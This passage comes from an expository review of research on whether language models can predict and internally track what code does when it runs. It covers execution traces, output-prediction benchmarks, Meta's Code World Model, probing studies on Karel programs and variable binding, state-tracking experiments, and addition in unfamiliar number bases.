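| return x | output is 32 | |

A trace gives the model more forward passes for longer programs and lets it look up earlier values instead of keeping them all in its activations. Nye and colleagues also point out that the model has to write a definite value at each step. An activation that is slightly inaccurate can still produce the token 16, so the next step starts from exactly 16.

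They tested the method on artificial programs like this one and on the real programs that Austin and colleagues collected. On the real programs, a task counted as solved only if the model got the output right for all three inputs.

| Programs and training | Direct prediction | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, solved examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Artificial, trained on 400 programs | 20% | 41.5% |
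| Real, trained on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Real, with 17,000 further programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| Real, with further traces and single lines of code | – | 26.6% |

The 26.5% depends on a lenient scoring rule. The model kept writing its final value next to the name of the returned variable instead of next to "output", and it would have scored close to zero under the original rule. The leniency seems fair because the mistake was in the format, not the value.

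With little training data, tracing did worse than direct prediction on the real programs by the strict count, but better over single inputs, where the tracing model got 24.6% right and the direct model 22.0%. To get more data, the researchers had the original model write 80 programs for each training task, ran them in Python and trained the tracing model on the recorded steps. Many of these programs didn't do what the task required, but a trace of a wrong program is still a correct example of how Python works. The tracing model then solved more than three times as many tasks as before, while a direct model trained on the same programs and their outputs got worse. The best tracing model was also trained on about 9 million single lines of Python with their effects, and 670,904 traces of programs that people had submitted to coding websites.

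The traces also indicate how the models reached their answers. After training on only 374 tasks, the model wrote a completely correct trace for 6.7% of inputs but gave the right output for 24.6%, so nearly three-quarters of its right answers followed a trace with mistakes. The best model wrote a completely correct trace for 41.9% of inputs and gave the right output for 46.0%. About nine in ten of its right answers therefore followed a completely correct trace, as one would expect if it reached them by following the steps.

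### Can a model understand code that it can't run?

Nye and colleagues infer from the failures of direct prediction that language models don't seem to "accurately represent the semantics of the code they write", meaning what the code does when it runs. This inference holds only if a network that represents what a program does could also work out its output under the test conditions, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

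A network with a fixed number of layers may have learned what every line of a program does and still be unable to work through enough lines in one forward pass. Similarly, most programmers couldn't say what a loop produces after 50 rounds without writing anything down, even if they understand the loop. With solved examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, Nye and colleagues' model scored 11% on artificial programs when it predicted the output directly and 26.5% when it could write out the steps. A failure to learn what the lines do therefore can't explain all of its errors in direct prediction.

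Austin and colleagues asked for the outputs of programs written by people, not by the models. A model could therefore have failed on a program for a task that it would have solved with different code, or not solved at all.

The evidence is mixed on whether writing good code requires the ability to predict what it does. If it did, training on one should improve the other. Austin and colleagues' largest model solved 3.6% more programming tasks after training on execution than after training on writing programs. But Nye and colleagues' best tracing model solved 54% of the tasks, compared with 62% for the original model. In the opposite direction, training on text produced by OpenAI's models had raised WizardCoder, an open model, from 53.7% to 73.2% on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short programs. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) found that WizardCoder was not significantly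 better at predicting outputs than the model it was built on.

These results suggest that a model can get much better at writing programs without getting better at predicting what they do. They fit a weaker version of Nye and colleagues' claim, namely that writing a correct program is poor evidence that the network can simulate it. They don't show that the network lacks any representation of what the code means. The comparison between prompts with and without the program is better evidence that the network has no such representation, because the 2021 model gained almost nothing from seeing the code, even though half of the programs had five lines or fewer.

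### Does a written state count as internal?

The values in a trace are in the text, not inside the network, so by the definition used here they are not part of an internal model. One could object that this distinction is arbitrary, because the model writes and reads the trace without outside help and the values in it affect the answer. For example, if the program doubles x and someone changes x from 16 to 17 in the trace, a model that follows the trace will double 17.

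But writing a program's state down demands much less of a network than tracking it internally. The network only has to find the current values and the next line, work out the effect of that line and write it down. It can then discard the result, because it can read it again on the next forward pass. A correct trace is therefore good evidence that the network has learned how each Python instruction changes the variables, but weak evidence that it can hold a program's state without writing it out. Researchers have used probes to look for unwritten states in the activations.

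Nye and colleagues' experiments on addition suggest that the ability to write out a calculation is largely separate from the ability to do it internally. They trained models with up to 1 billion weights to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out every column and carry, and then trained them further to give the sum immediately. These models did not do significantly better than models trained only to give the sum immediately.

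### Execution benchmarks since 2024

Gu and colleagues built CRUXEval, the test that most later work on execution uses. It consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. A language model generated the functions, and the researchers removed any that needed difficult arithmetic or long computations, so that a good programmer could solve each one in their head in about a minute. Because the functions were new, models at the time could not have memorised their outputs from training text.

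GPT-4 correctly predicted 63% of the outputs directly and 81% when it reasoned step by step first. The best open model correctly predicted 44% directly. GPT-4 made one of its errors on a function that removes every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e" from the end of what remains. For the input "xxxxaaee", the first step does nothing because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", the result of removing the letters in the opposite order. A heuristic such as "this function strips a's and e's from the end" would produce the same answer. Yet when Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an input that produces "xxxxaa", it correctly gave "xxxxaae".

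Such short functions are no longer much of a challenge. Meta's 32-billion-weight Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), scored 94.3% on output prediction. Researchers have therefore turned to longer and more varied programs.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025), in *SURGE*, collected 1,160 problems in eight areas, including programs in seven languages, solutions to programming contests, whole code repositories, faulty programs, and mathematical proofs in a formal language. They tested 21 models, with and without written steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average across the areas, scoring 51.6 out of 100 for direct answers and 59.5 with written steps. These averages combine exact matches with measures of similarity, so they are not percentages of problems solved. Lyu, Huang and colleagues, in *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code*, describe a benchmark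 called WoC, which has the same number of problems in the same eight areas and appears to be SURGE under a new name. The paper treats output prediction as a test of whether a model is a "world model" of code.

The scores for each area are more informative than the averages. The table compares Claude with Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model trained mainly for programming.

| Area | Claude, direct | Claude, with steps | Qwen Coder, direct | Qwen Coder, with steps |
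|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 88.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Contest solutions | 81.6 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 46.1 |
| Code repositories | 57.3 | 62.3 | 20.9 | 19.7 |
| Error messages of faulty C++ programs | 9.1 | 16.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Qwen Coder did far better on contest solutions than on ordinary Python programs when it answered directly, and its score fell by almost 30 points when it wrote out its reasoning. Both results would be strange if the model executed the code, since contest solutions are usually harder to follow and written steps should help. Lyu and colleagues took the contest solutions from public collections of solutions to well-known problems, so the model may have recognised the problem and recalled the answer to a standard example, or inferred the answer from the purpose of the program. The researchers removed comments that could give away the output, but the model could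 still have recognised the problem. The score may also have fallen because a small model makes many mistakes when it reasons at length.

All these programs follow the ordinary rules of their languages, so a model can score well by relying on what code usually does. Experiments with altered rules test more directly whether models do this.

### A model trained on execution traces

Meta's researchers argue that ordinary training teaches a model what code looks like but not what it does, so they trained CWM on the recorded steps of more than 120 million Python functions. The format is similar to Nye and colleagues'. Each step shows the line that Python executes and the local variables, with dots replacing unchanged values. The training data also included traces from over 21,000 code repositories, 75 million plain-English descriptions of execution, and 3 million records of software agents working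 on programming tasks.

The researchers compared versions of a smaller, 8-billion-weight model trained with and without the traces. Adding the traces raised its score on CRUXEval's output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on the reverse task, finding an input that leads to a given output, rose only from 45.8% to 51.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model solved 18.4% of the problems when trained with the traces and 18.6% without them.

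So the training mostly improved the skill being practised. A programmer who learned to predict outputs by understanding the functions better would probably also get better at finding inputs and faults. Andreas's orrery, which can only be cranked forward, is a fair comparison. In *CWM*, Meta's researchers nevertheless hope that such models will support reasoning about code without an interpreter. They give a few examples of the model checking its own program by predicting the output.

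Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined where CWM fails. Using its trace format, CWM predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly. Excluding a few cases in which the trace became too long to finish, strings made up 73% of the failures, compared with 46% of the correct outputs.

To test whether strings were the problem, Rahmani built programs from simple nested functions, each working on the result of the last. With five nested functions on numbers, lists and other non-string data, CWM was right in all 70 cases. Ten cases for each kind of data are too few to establish near-perfect accuracy on any one of them, but 70 out of 70 makes a general weakness in nesting unlikely. With strings, accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five.

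CWM was right 95.3% of the time when it was given the same string functions one at a time. If its errors were independent, it should have got about 79% of the five-function programs right. Rahmani attributes the difference to tokens. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone, but that token doesn't occur in the tokenised form of "a-.-.b", so a model that has to split "a-.-.b" at each "-." can't simply look for the matching token. Each string operation may also produce a string with quite different tokens, which makes the next operation harder.

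This is plausible, given how much the grouping of digits affects addition, but Rahmani did not change the tokens alone, whereas Singh and Strouse did so with commas in long numbers. The nested functions also produce increasingly odd strings, which a model that relies on familiar patterns would handle badly for reasons unrelated to tokens. Rewriting the failed programs so that each intermediate value had its own variable helped only slightly, raising the score for five functions from 25% to 28%.

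### How many steps before an error?

A model that has learned every rule can still fail on a long program, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps, as it does with the number of columns in a long sum. If its errors are independent, a model that is right on 99% of steps completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time, but 128 steps only 28% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing 128 steps without error, it would need an error rate below one in 1,200 steps.

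Rahmani measured this with a programming version of the shell game, in which a player tracks what is under each cup as a dealer shuffles them. The program sets five variables to numbers, and each of the following 8 to 128 lines rearranges them, for example with "a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d". Each line is easy, and the difficulty comes only from the number of lines. CWM wrote out all five values after every line, yet its accuracy fell as the programs got longer and had dropped to zero by 64 lines, according to Rahmani's blog post, also titled *Debugging Code World Models*. GPT-5 also got worse rapidly, but the comparison is uneven because Rahmani told GPT-5 to give only the final values.

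When CWM made errors, it had, surprisingly, usually updated the variables correctly but written the wrong next line of code. In a shortened example with three variables, a = 6, b = 8 and c = 6, and the next line is "a, b, c = b, a, c". CWM instead wrote "a, b, c = c, a, b", which wasn't in the program, and then gave the values that would be correct after that line. Everything it wrote afterwards was based on the wrong values.

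Rahmani then supplied the correct line at each step and left the model to predict only the values. CWM reached about 90% even with 128 lines, and Rahmani concludes that it can carry a state forward over long sequences. The paper and the blog post differ on a detail that affects how strong this evidence is. The paper mentions only correct lines of code. If nothing else was supplied, CWM had to get a chain of 128 updates right. The blog post says the correct values were also put back after each line. If so, an earlier mistake could not affect the final answer, and 90% is only the accuracy of a single update late in a long text.

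Either way, supplying the lines removes part of the task, because a program's state includes the position in the code as well as the values of its variables. A model that invents the next line has lost track of that position. The correct line was in the prompt, so CWM only had to find and copy it. Its error was therefore a failure to follow the program rather than to understand what the lines do.

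According to the blog post, the trace format means that CWM never has to track values for more than one step. Its success is therefore compatible with theoretical work on the limits of what transformers can track in their activations. The drawback is that a loop that runs thousands of times needs thousands of written states. CWM failed on six of the CRUXEval functions because their traces exceeded the length limit, and on another 17 because it made a mistake in following a loop or miscounted.

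### Predicting failures, memory use and running time

*Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (Bogomolov and Zharov, 2026) tested whether 12 models could predict more than a program's output. It used 435 examples from SWE-bench Verified, each involving a test run in a real software library. Each model received the relevant code and had to predict whether the test would pass, which type of exception (error) it would raise if it failed, how much memory and time it would need, and which functions and lines would use the most of each.

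Most models missed more than half of the failing tests because they tended to predict that tests would pass. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 34.5% of the failures, GPT-5.4 23.5% and CWM 21.0%. Bogomolov and Zharov suggest that the models rely on names and other natural language in the code, which describe what the code should do, instead of working out what it does. This heuristic works on most code but fails on faulty code.

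GPT-5.5 was the exception. It identified 73.5% of the failing tests, and 98.7% of its predictions of failure were correct. This is a large improvement over GPT-5.4, and it is now hard to defend a general claim that language models can't foresee failures. The improvement may not be due to better simulation, since the faults and their corrections are public and a model may recognise code it has seen discussed.

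The models predicted memory use and running time poorly. Even the best, GPT-5.4, was off by a factor of almost four on average for both. But these errors are weaker evidence about whether the models have an internal model of the program. Running time depends on the computer as well as the code, so someone who could follow every variable perfectly might still get it wrong.

The most telling results concern which lines run, since the program and its input do determine that. When the models listed the functions that would take the most time or memory, at most a third of the functions they named had run. The function that took the most time or memory was among a model's first five guesses in at most 17% of cases. These programs are far longer than those in CRUXEval, and the models had to give a short explanation and all their predictions in a single answer, so they may have failed because they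 lacked room to trace the execution. But the results do show that current models can't reliably predict how a large program will run just by reading it.

CWM did worse than Qwen3-30B, an open model of similar size, in most of these tests, and it predicted a running time of zero in 247 cases. Its training may partly explain this, because Meta's traces record local variables but leave out global variables and effects outside the program, and their format doesn't represent time or memory. CWM learned to predict what the traces contain, but that knowledge didn't extend to other effects of running the same code.

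## Program state inside models trained on code

A model may correctly predict a program's output without holding any of the program's intermediate values in its activations. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for these values in a model whose training text never contained them.

### A robot on a grid

The programs are in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid where some squares hold obstacles or markers. Jin and Rinard used five instructions (move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker) and no loops or conditions.

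The researchers generated 500,000 random programs, each with 6 to 10 instructions for a robot on a grid, and trained a transformer with 350 million weights to predict the next token. Each training example showed five starting grids and the grids the program turned them into, followed by the program. The text showed where the robot started and finished but never where it was in between.

In the test, the model received five new pairs of grids and had to write a program that fitted all of them. For the first half of training it succeeded about 10% of the time, often by repeating one program regardless of the grids. In the third quarter it learned to write varied programs, but only 25% of them were right. Accuracy improved most in the last quarter, reaching 92.4%.

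While the model wrote, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations and ran the unfinished program on the starting grids. They then trained probes to read from the activations which direction the robot was facing, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They combined the three accuracies into one score. At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, and probes with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%. Over the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs both rose and were closely correlated. The correlation would be expected if the model uses the robot's state to choose its instructions, but it could also have another cause.

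The model may have recalled some of these states from training. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the training data never included the grid that results from a shorter one, yet the probes could read the early states too. For the robot's position, the most powerful probe's accuracy fell steadily from 93.3% after one instruction to 74.9% after five and 62.9% after eight. Errors that build up from step to step would produce this decline, but the robot also becomes harder to locate by guessing as it moves further. The results for the robot's direction suggest some recall, because the linear probe's accuracy rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, the shortest length in the training data.

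The model could also have inferred the robot's state from the final grids in its prompt, which showed where the robot ended up. To test this, Jin and Rinard replaced them with empty grids and fed the model the original programs. The most powerful probe still scored 82.5% for the state after the last instruction the model had read, compared with 85.6% in the main experiment.

The evidence that the model represents future states is weaker. For the state two instructions ahead, the most powerful probe scored 77.3%. Someone who knew the current state exactly and assumed it wouldn't change would score 75.6%. For one instruction ahead, the probe did worse than this assumption. Jin and Rinard point out that the probe's score falls more slowly with distance than the score from this assumption, and they conclude that the activations contain information about instructions the model hasn't yet written.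 This is plausible, but near the end of a program one can also infer much of what is coming from the final grids.

### Did the probe learn the meanings itself?

As with the Othello network, the more powerful probes may have computed some of the information they seemed to find in the activations. Suppose the activations contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. A powerful probe trained on the robot's true positions could learn that "move" means one step forward and work out the position itself. The probe, not the model, would then have learned what the instructions mean, since the model would only have stored the text.

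To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions but kept the model and its programs the same. The "flip" version swaps left and right. In the "adversarial" version, turnRight moves the robot forward, move and putMarker turn it left, and turnLeft and pickMarker turn it right. The table tracks a robot that starts facing north, with no obstacles nearby.

| Instruction | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
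|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | at start, facing east | at start, facing west | 1 north, facing north |
| move | 1 east, facing east | 1 west, facing west | 1 north, facing west |
| turnLeft | 1 east, facing north | 1 west, facing north | 1 north, facing north |

The researchers reran the programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the new states from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones. The scores for the current state were as follows.

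| Probe | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the altered meanings. This is good evidence that the activations contain more than a record of the text.

The probes may still have done some interpreting of their own. In Karel, putMarker leaves the robot's direction and position unchanged, but under the adversarial meanings it turns the robot left, so the original direction and position don't determine the adversarial ones. Some of the 76.1% accuracy on the adversarial meanings will come from lucky guesses, but much of the rest probably comes from the probe learning to interpret the model's record of the instructions. If so, the same probe's 82.3% on the original meanings overstates how much of the state the model had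 worked out.

The adversarial meanings may also be harder to follow, because four of the five instructions turn the robot, rather than two of the five. The flip version avoids this problem, since every path becomes its mirror image. But a probe can easily convert a state into its mirror image, so the drop should be small even if the model tracks the state perfectly, and it was only 1.7 to 5.9 points. It was close to zero early in training and grew as the model wrote more correct programs, which a fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't explain. When the final grids were missing, however, the drop for the last instruction the model had read was at most 0.7 points, while the adversarial drop was still 4.8 to 15.1 points.

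Jin and Rinard call their control an intervention, but it changed the meanings and not the model's activations, so they didn't test whether changing the robot's stored position would change the next instruction. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, cautions that a model's later layers may not be able to use what an outside probe can read, and that caution applies here. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, the experiment supports a learned model of the robot's state but doesn't show whether that learned model is causal.

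### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did change activations, in a network that reads programs like this one:

```
a = 4
b = a
c = 7
d = b
#d:
```

The last line requires the value of d. One way to find it is to run the program from the top and keep a table of all the variables.

| After line | a | b | c | d |
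|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4 | 4 | | | |
| b = a | 4 | 4 | | |
| c = 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | |
| d = b | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Another way is to start from the question and work backwards, from d to b, from b to a and from a to 4. This takes three steps and never uses c. A heuristic that always outputs the number in the first line would also output 4, but it would give the same answer if the question were about c.

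Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs. Each had 16 assignments and a question that required following a chain of one to four steps, with other chains as distractors. The model was over 99.9% accurate on new programs. It did about as well when the researchers left a tenth of the combinations of variables and numbers out of the training data.

The network learned in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Then it began to answer with the number in the first line, or sometimes the second, and its accuracy jumped to 56% because long chains tended to start near the top. After about 14,000 training steps, its accuracy began to climb again as it learned to follow chains wherever they started.

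The researchers tested causation with activation patching. They changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 4 to 9, and inserted the resulting activations into a run of the original program, one token and one layer at a time. This changed the answer to 9 mostly at tokens on the right-hand side of the chain's assignments, which in the example are the 4 in the first line, the a in "b = a" and the b in "d = b". The value passed from one of these tokens to the next in layers 6 to 9, and attention heads in layer 11 moved it to the end. The network also kept numbers and variable names in separate parts of its activations. Replacing only the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and replacing only the part for names did so in 87%.

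The network kept its first-line heuristic through all of this. When the answer was in the first line, the network usually copied it straight to the end in an early layer. Its accuracy on these programs dropped sharply when they were much shorter or longer than the ones in training. When the answer was further down, accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines and for chains of up to 13 steps. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition eventually lost its stored answers, but this one added a more general mechanism alongside its heuristic. The account of that mechanism is incomplete. The signal faded partway along four-step chains, and it isn't clear how a 12-layer network that uses about one layer per step can follow 13 steps.

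Wu and colleagues also used linear probes to look for a complete table of variables at the end of each line. Even at the best layer, the probes got the whole table right only 8.9% of the time and individual variables' values right 30.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that the network tracks only the variables it needs.

This conclusion needs qualifying because the values are probably all in the network, spread over the lines that define them rather than gathered in the one place that was probed. Information in the network flows only from left to right, and the question comes last. When the network processes "d = b", the input so far doesn't show whether the question will be about d, so the network has to compute the value of each line that might matter.

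### When each step depends on the last

In the example, each variable keeps its first value. Adding "a = 9" after "b = a" would leave b and d at 4, but the network would have to track which value of a each line refers to. A line such as "x = x + 1" is harder still because the new value depends on the old one, so no single earlier line contains the answer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks problems from variables that never change, to variables that do, to assignments that refer to themselves, to any process with a finite number of states.

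Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the harder kinds of state tracking. They trained small transformers, some already pretrained on text, to predict the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 reorderings. Many other problems, including simulating simple machines, can be turned into the five-object version.

Suppose three objects are in the order ABC, and four swaps follow: the first two objects, the last two, the first two again and the last two again. Applying the swaps one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. A network that worked like this would need a new layer for every swap. But the first two swaps together move the first object to the end, and so do the last two swaps. Moving the first object to the end twice turns ABC into CAB, so a network that combines the swaps in pairs needs two layers instead of four. Each further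 layer can double the number of reorderings covered, so seven layers are enough for 100.

To test whether a network combines neighbouring steps, the researchers changed the first reordering in a sequence, which changed the final arrangement. They then restored the original activations for the first few tokens at one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In a network that combines steps this way, information about the first reordering should move to later and later tokens, and the number of tokens that must be restored should roughly double with each layer. The results fitted this pattern, and the researchers found no evidence of a network that applied the steps one at a time.

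Some of the networks also used a shortcut. Every reordering is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and counting the odd reorderings shows whether the final arrangement is even or odd. The four swaps above make an even total, so the final arrangement must be ABC, BCA or CAB. These networks first learned to tell even from odd, for sequences of any length up to 100, and later learned to choose among the remaining arrangements. Networks without the shortcut learned both together. Even the order of the training examples could determine which method a network learned. Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the length they had been trained on and then failed quickly, though those without the shortcut were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

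Halfway through its layers, such a network holds the combined effect of a stretch of steps rather than the current arrangement of the objects. A probe for the current arrangement would therefore find little there, although the network has already done much of the computation. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that the patterns they found are necessary but not sufficient for the methods they describe. They also leave open whether language models use the same methods for text, since they trained these networks on the task itself.

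### Larger models

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined much larger models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and CodeLlama, which Meta trained on code, with 13 billion. Each prompt was an English text that listed the contents of seven boxes, described how someone added, removed or moved objects, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

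At the last token, probes could detect with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box in question. Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy, with chance at about 12%. Tang and colleagues also failed to find a box's updated contents at the phrases that described the changes. This suggests that the state was not spread over the text as in Wu and colleagues' network, a possibility the last-token results alone left open. The models also did not work through the box's earlier contents layer by layer at the last token. They seem to gather everything relevant at once when they reach the question.

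CodeLlama marks a removed object with a kind of tag, which makes the model less likely to name that object. When the researchers erased the tag from the activations at the word for the object, the model named the object again. Erasing the same information at the box number had no effect. The model therefore treats a removed object as gone from every box, which gives the right answer on the standard test because no object in that test is in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out.

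| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| The text removes a pill from Box 0, and Box 3 also contains a pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is odd, and a person might also take it for a mistake. The second is a fair test, and both models often failed it. Erasing the tag corrected 73% to 74% of these failures, so the tag seems to be their main cause. The 70-billion-parameter model almost never failed in the third situation, so it must somehow take the order of events into account.

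Newer models still have trouble with long sequences of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that no pretrained model it tested, including closed frontier models, could reliably solve even the problems in which assignments refer to themselves. As with direct output prediction, some of these failures may only mean that the model had too few layers.

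### Tracked state or familiar text?

Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) argue in *Thinking Machines*, a review first posted in 2025, that models don't simulate the code they write. Programmers declare, update and use variables in predictable ways, and loops follow stable templates. According to the review, a model learns these regularities and reconstructs the state from them, so it appears to track the state until the code departs from familiar patterns. The authors accept that transformers could in principle represent and update a state, but say this is difficult for practical reasons, such as training that rarely checks intermediate states.

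The experiment with boxes gives some support to the claim that models reconstruct the state when they need it, rather than keeping track of it. But reconstruction can be perfectly reliable. A programmer who hasn't kept a variable's value in mind can still get it right by scrolling up to its last assignment.

The more serious claim is that the reconstruction depends on familiar text, but small networks can do it without. Wu and colleagues' programs were random, with single letters for names, and the network followed chains three times as long as any it had seen. Production models, however, learn from code full of conventions, and a rule that works on ordinary text may be good enough to reduce their errors in training. CodeLlama's removal tag is such a rule and counts in favour of the review's argument, although it comes from English descriptions rather than code.

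To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need programs whose text suggests one state while execution produces another. In the chain with "a = 9" added after "b = a", a model that represents the state should store 9 for a and 4 for b. Changing the stored value of b to 6 before the model reads "d = b" should make d 6 and leave a at 9. If the model relies on templates, this change should work in code that looks familiar and fail in code that doesn't, even when both take the same number of steps.

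Models trained on execution traces offer another test, because their training includes the intermediate states that Asperti and colleagues find missing. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) goes beyond Meta's Code World Model by training models to predict the next state after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function. Comparing the activations of Meta's smaller models with and without trace training on unfamiliar programs would show whether learning to write down states also leads a model to hold them in its activations.

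## Changing, combining and reasoning with a model

Researchers don't normally distinguish between producing a model, changing it, combining it with another model and reasoning with it. The distinction is useful because most experiments test only one or two of these operations, and readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about all four.

Addition in base 9 can illustrate each of them. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the places in a number are worth 1, 9 and 81 instead of 1, 10 and 100. The numeral 36 means three nines and six, or thirty-three. A learner who works out this system from solved sums, or writes down its rule for carrying, has produced a model. A learner who already knows base 10 can mutate that model instead. The only change to the rule is that a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10, but this has many consequences.

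| Question | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What comes after 8? | 9 | 10 |
| 36 + 48 | 84 | 85 |
| 85 − 48 | 37 | 36 |
| 85 + 4 | 89 | 100 |

A language model that gets the first row right and the others wrong has registered the change without carrying it through.

Merging joins the new rule to something else, such as knowledge of how programs store values:

```
x = 36
y = 48
total = x + y
print(total + 4)
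```

In base 9, this program prints 100. A model that kept using base 10 would answer 88. One that used base 9 only for the first addition would answer 89, which isn't a valid base 9 number. Reasoning over the merged model means using it to answer further questions, such as which value of y makes the program print 100 when x is 36. Working backwards gives 48 in base 9 and 60 in base 10.

### Addition in other bases

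Language models may struggle with this change, because the mechanisms researchers have found in them are tied to base 10. An entry for 6 + 8 in Claude's table of last digits would give 4, but in base 9 the last digit is 5. The circles on which GPT-J places numbers have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, none of which suits base 9.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. The prompt stated the base. To check that the models understood the base, the researchers also asked which number follows a given one. In base 9, 40 follows 38. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

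| Base | Sums, answered at once | Sums, with written steps | Sums, with steps and 16 examples | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

Without examples, GPT-4 usually named the next number in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong, so it often recognized the change of base but failed to apply it when adding. GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 did even worse. When they answered immediately, they got at least 98.7% of the sums right in base 10 and at most 6.6% in base 9. But they named the next number in base 9 correctly only 47.5% to 77% of the time, so they may not have understood what base 9 is.

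GPT-4 must have applied base 9 at least some of the time to score 23.4%. Some sums have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, such as 12 + 13 = 25. By the author's calculation, this is true of about 24% of random two-digit sums in base 9, so a model could get about GPT-4's score on a random set by ignoring the base. But the test can't have contained many such sums, because Claude would then have scored far more than 0.2% just by ignoring the base.

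Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the other bases may be slightly harder than base 10. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. Column addition is almost the same in both, and numbers in base 8 are if anything longer. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and hardly ever use 9 or 11, and all four models did better in 8 and 16. How often a base occurs in text seems to matter more than how far it is from 10.

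GPT-4's decline on longer sums is harder to interpret. With written steps, it still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, but only 14.6% in base 9 and 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues see this as an effect of memorisation, because a model that recalls its answers should do as well on longer sums. Recall is doubtful for four-digit sums in base 10, however, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. The accuracy of a procedure that rarely goes wrong would also fall slowly as sums get longer. If GPT-4's 38.6% on two-digit sums in base 9 came from independent errors in each column, it should get about 15% of four-digit sums right, close to the actual 14.6%. For base 16, though, the same calculation gives 55%, far above the actual 9.1%.

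A single solved example raised GPT-4's score in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised it in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. GPT-4 evidently had most of what it needed but often failed to apply it. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap, which they doubt more examples would close. In base 9, the last eight examples added less than three percentage points.

A common reply is that people also do worse in unfamiliar bases. Wu and colleagues accept that this might be true under time pressure, but expect people to succeed given time to work carefully and check their answers. They didn't test any people, but the hypothesis is reasonable, since anyone who knows the rule can add two-digit numbers in base 9 on paper. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that can write out its steps, and even with 16 examples GPT-4 got about one sum in nine wrong.

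Recent reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, which gives them far more room to work through a problem than GPT-4 had. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight of them on addition and multiplication of one- to ten-digit numbers in base 7 and base 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Similar accuracy on the first attempt could go with very different shares of problems solved at least once.

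A low score on the first attempt doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. Two models could each solve 10% of base 7 problems on the first attempt for different reasons. One knows the rule but makes so many slips that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. In 32 attempts, it will solve about 97% of the problems at least once. The other has memorised the answers to a tenth of the problems and has no method for the rest, so it will stay at 10% however often it tries.

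Models' written answers also show how they deal with an unfamiliar base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints sample answers to 66 + 50 in base 7, which is 146. In some, the model works column by column. It adds 6 and 5 to get 11, divides by 7, writes down the remainder of 4 and carries 1. In others, it converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146 in base 7.

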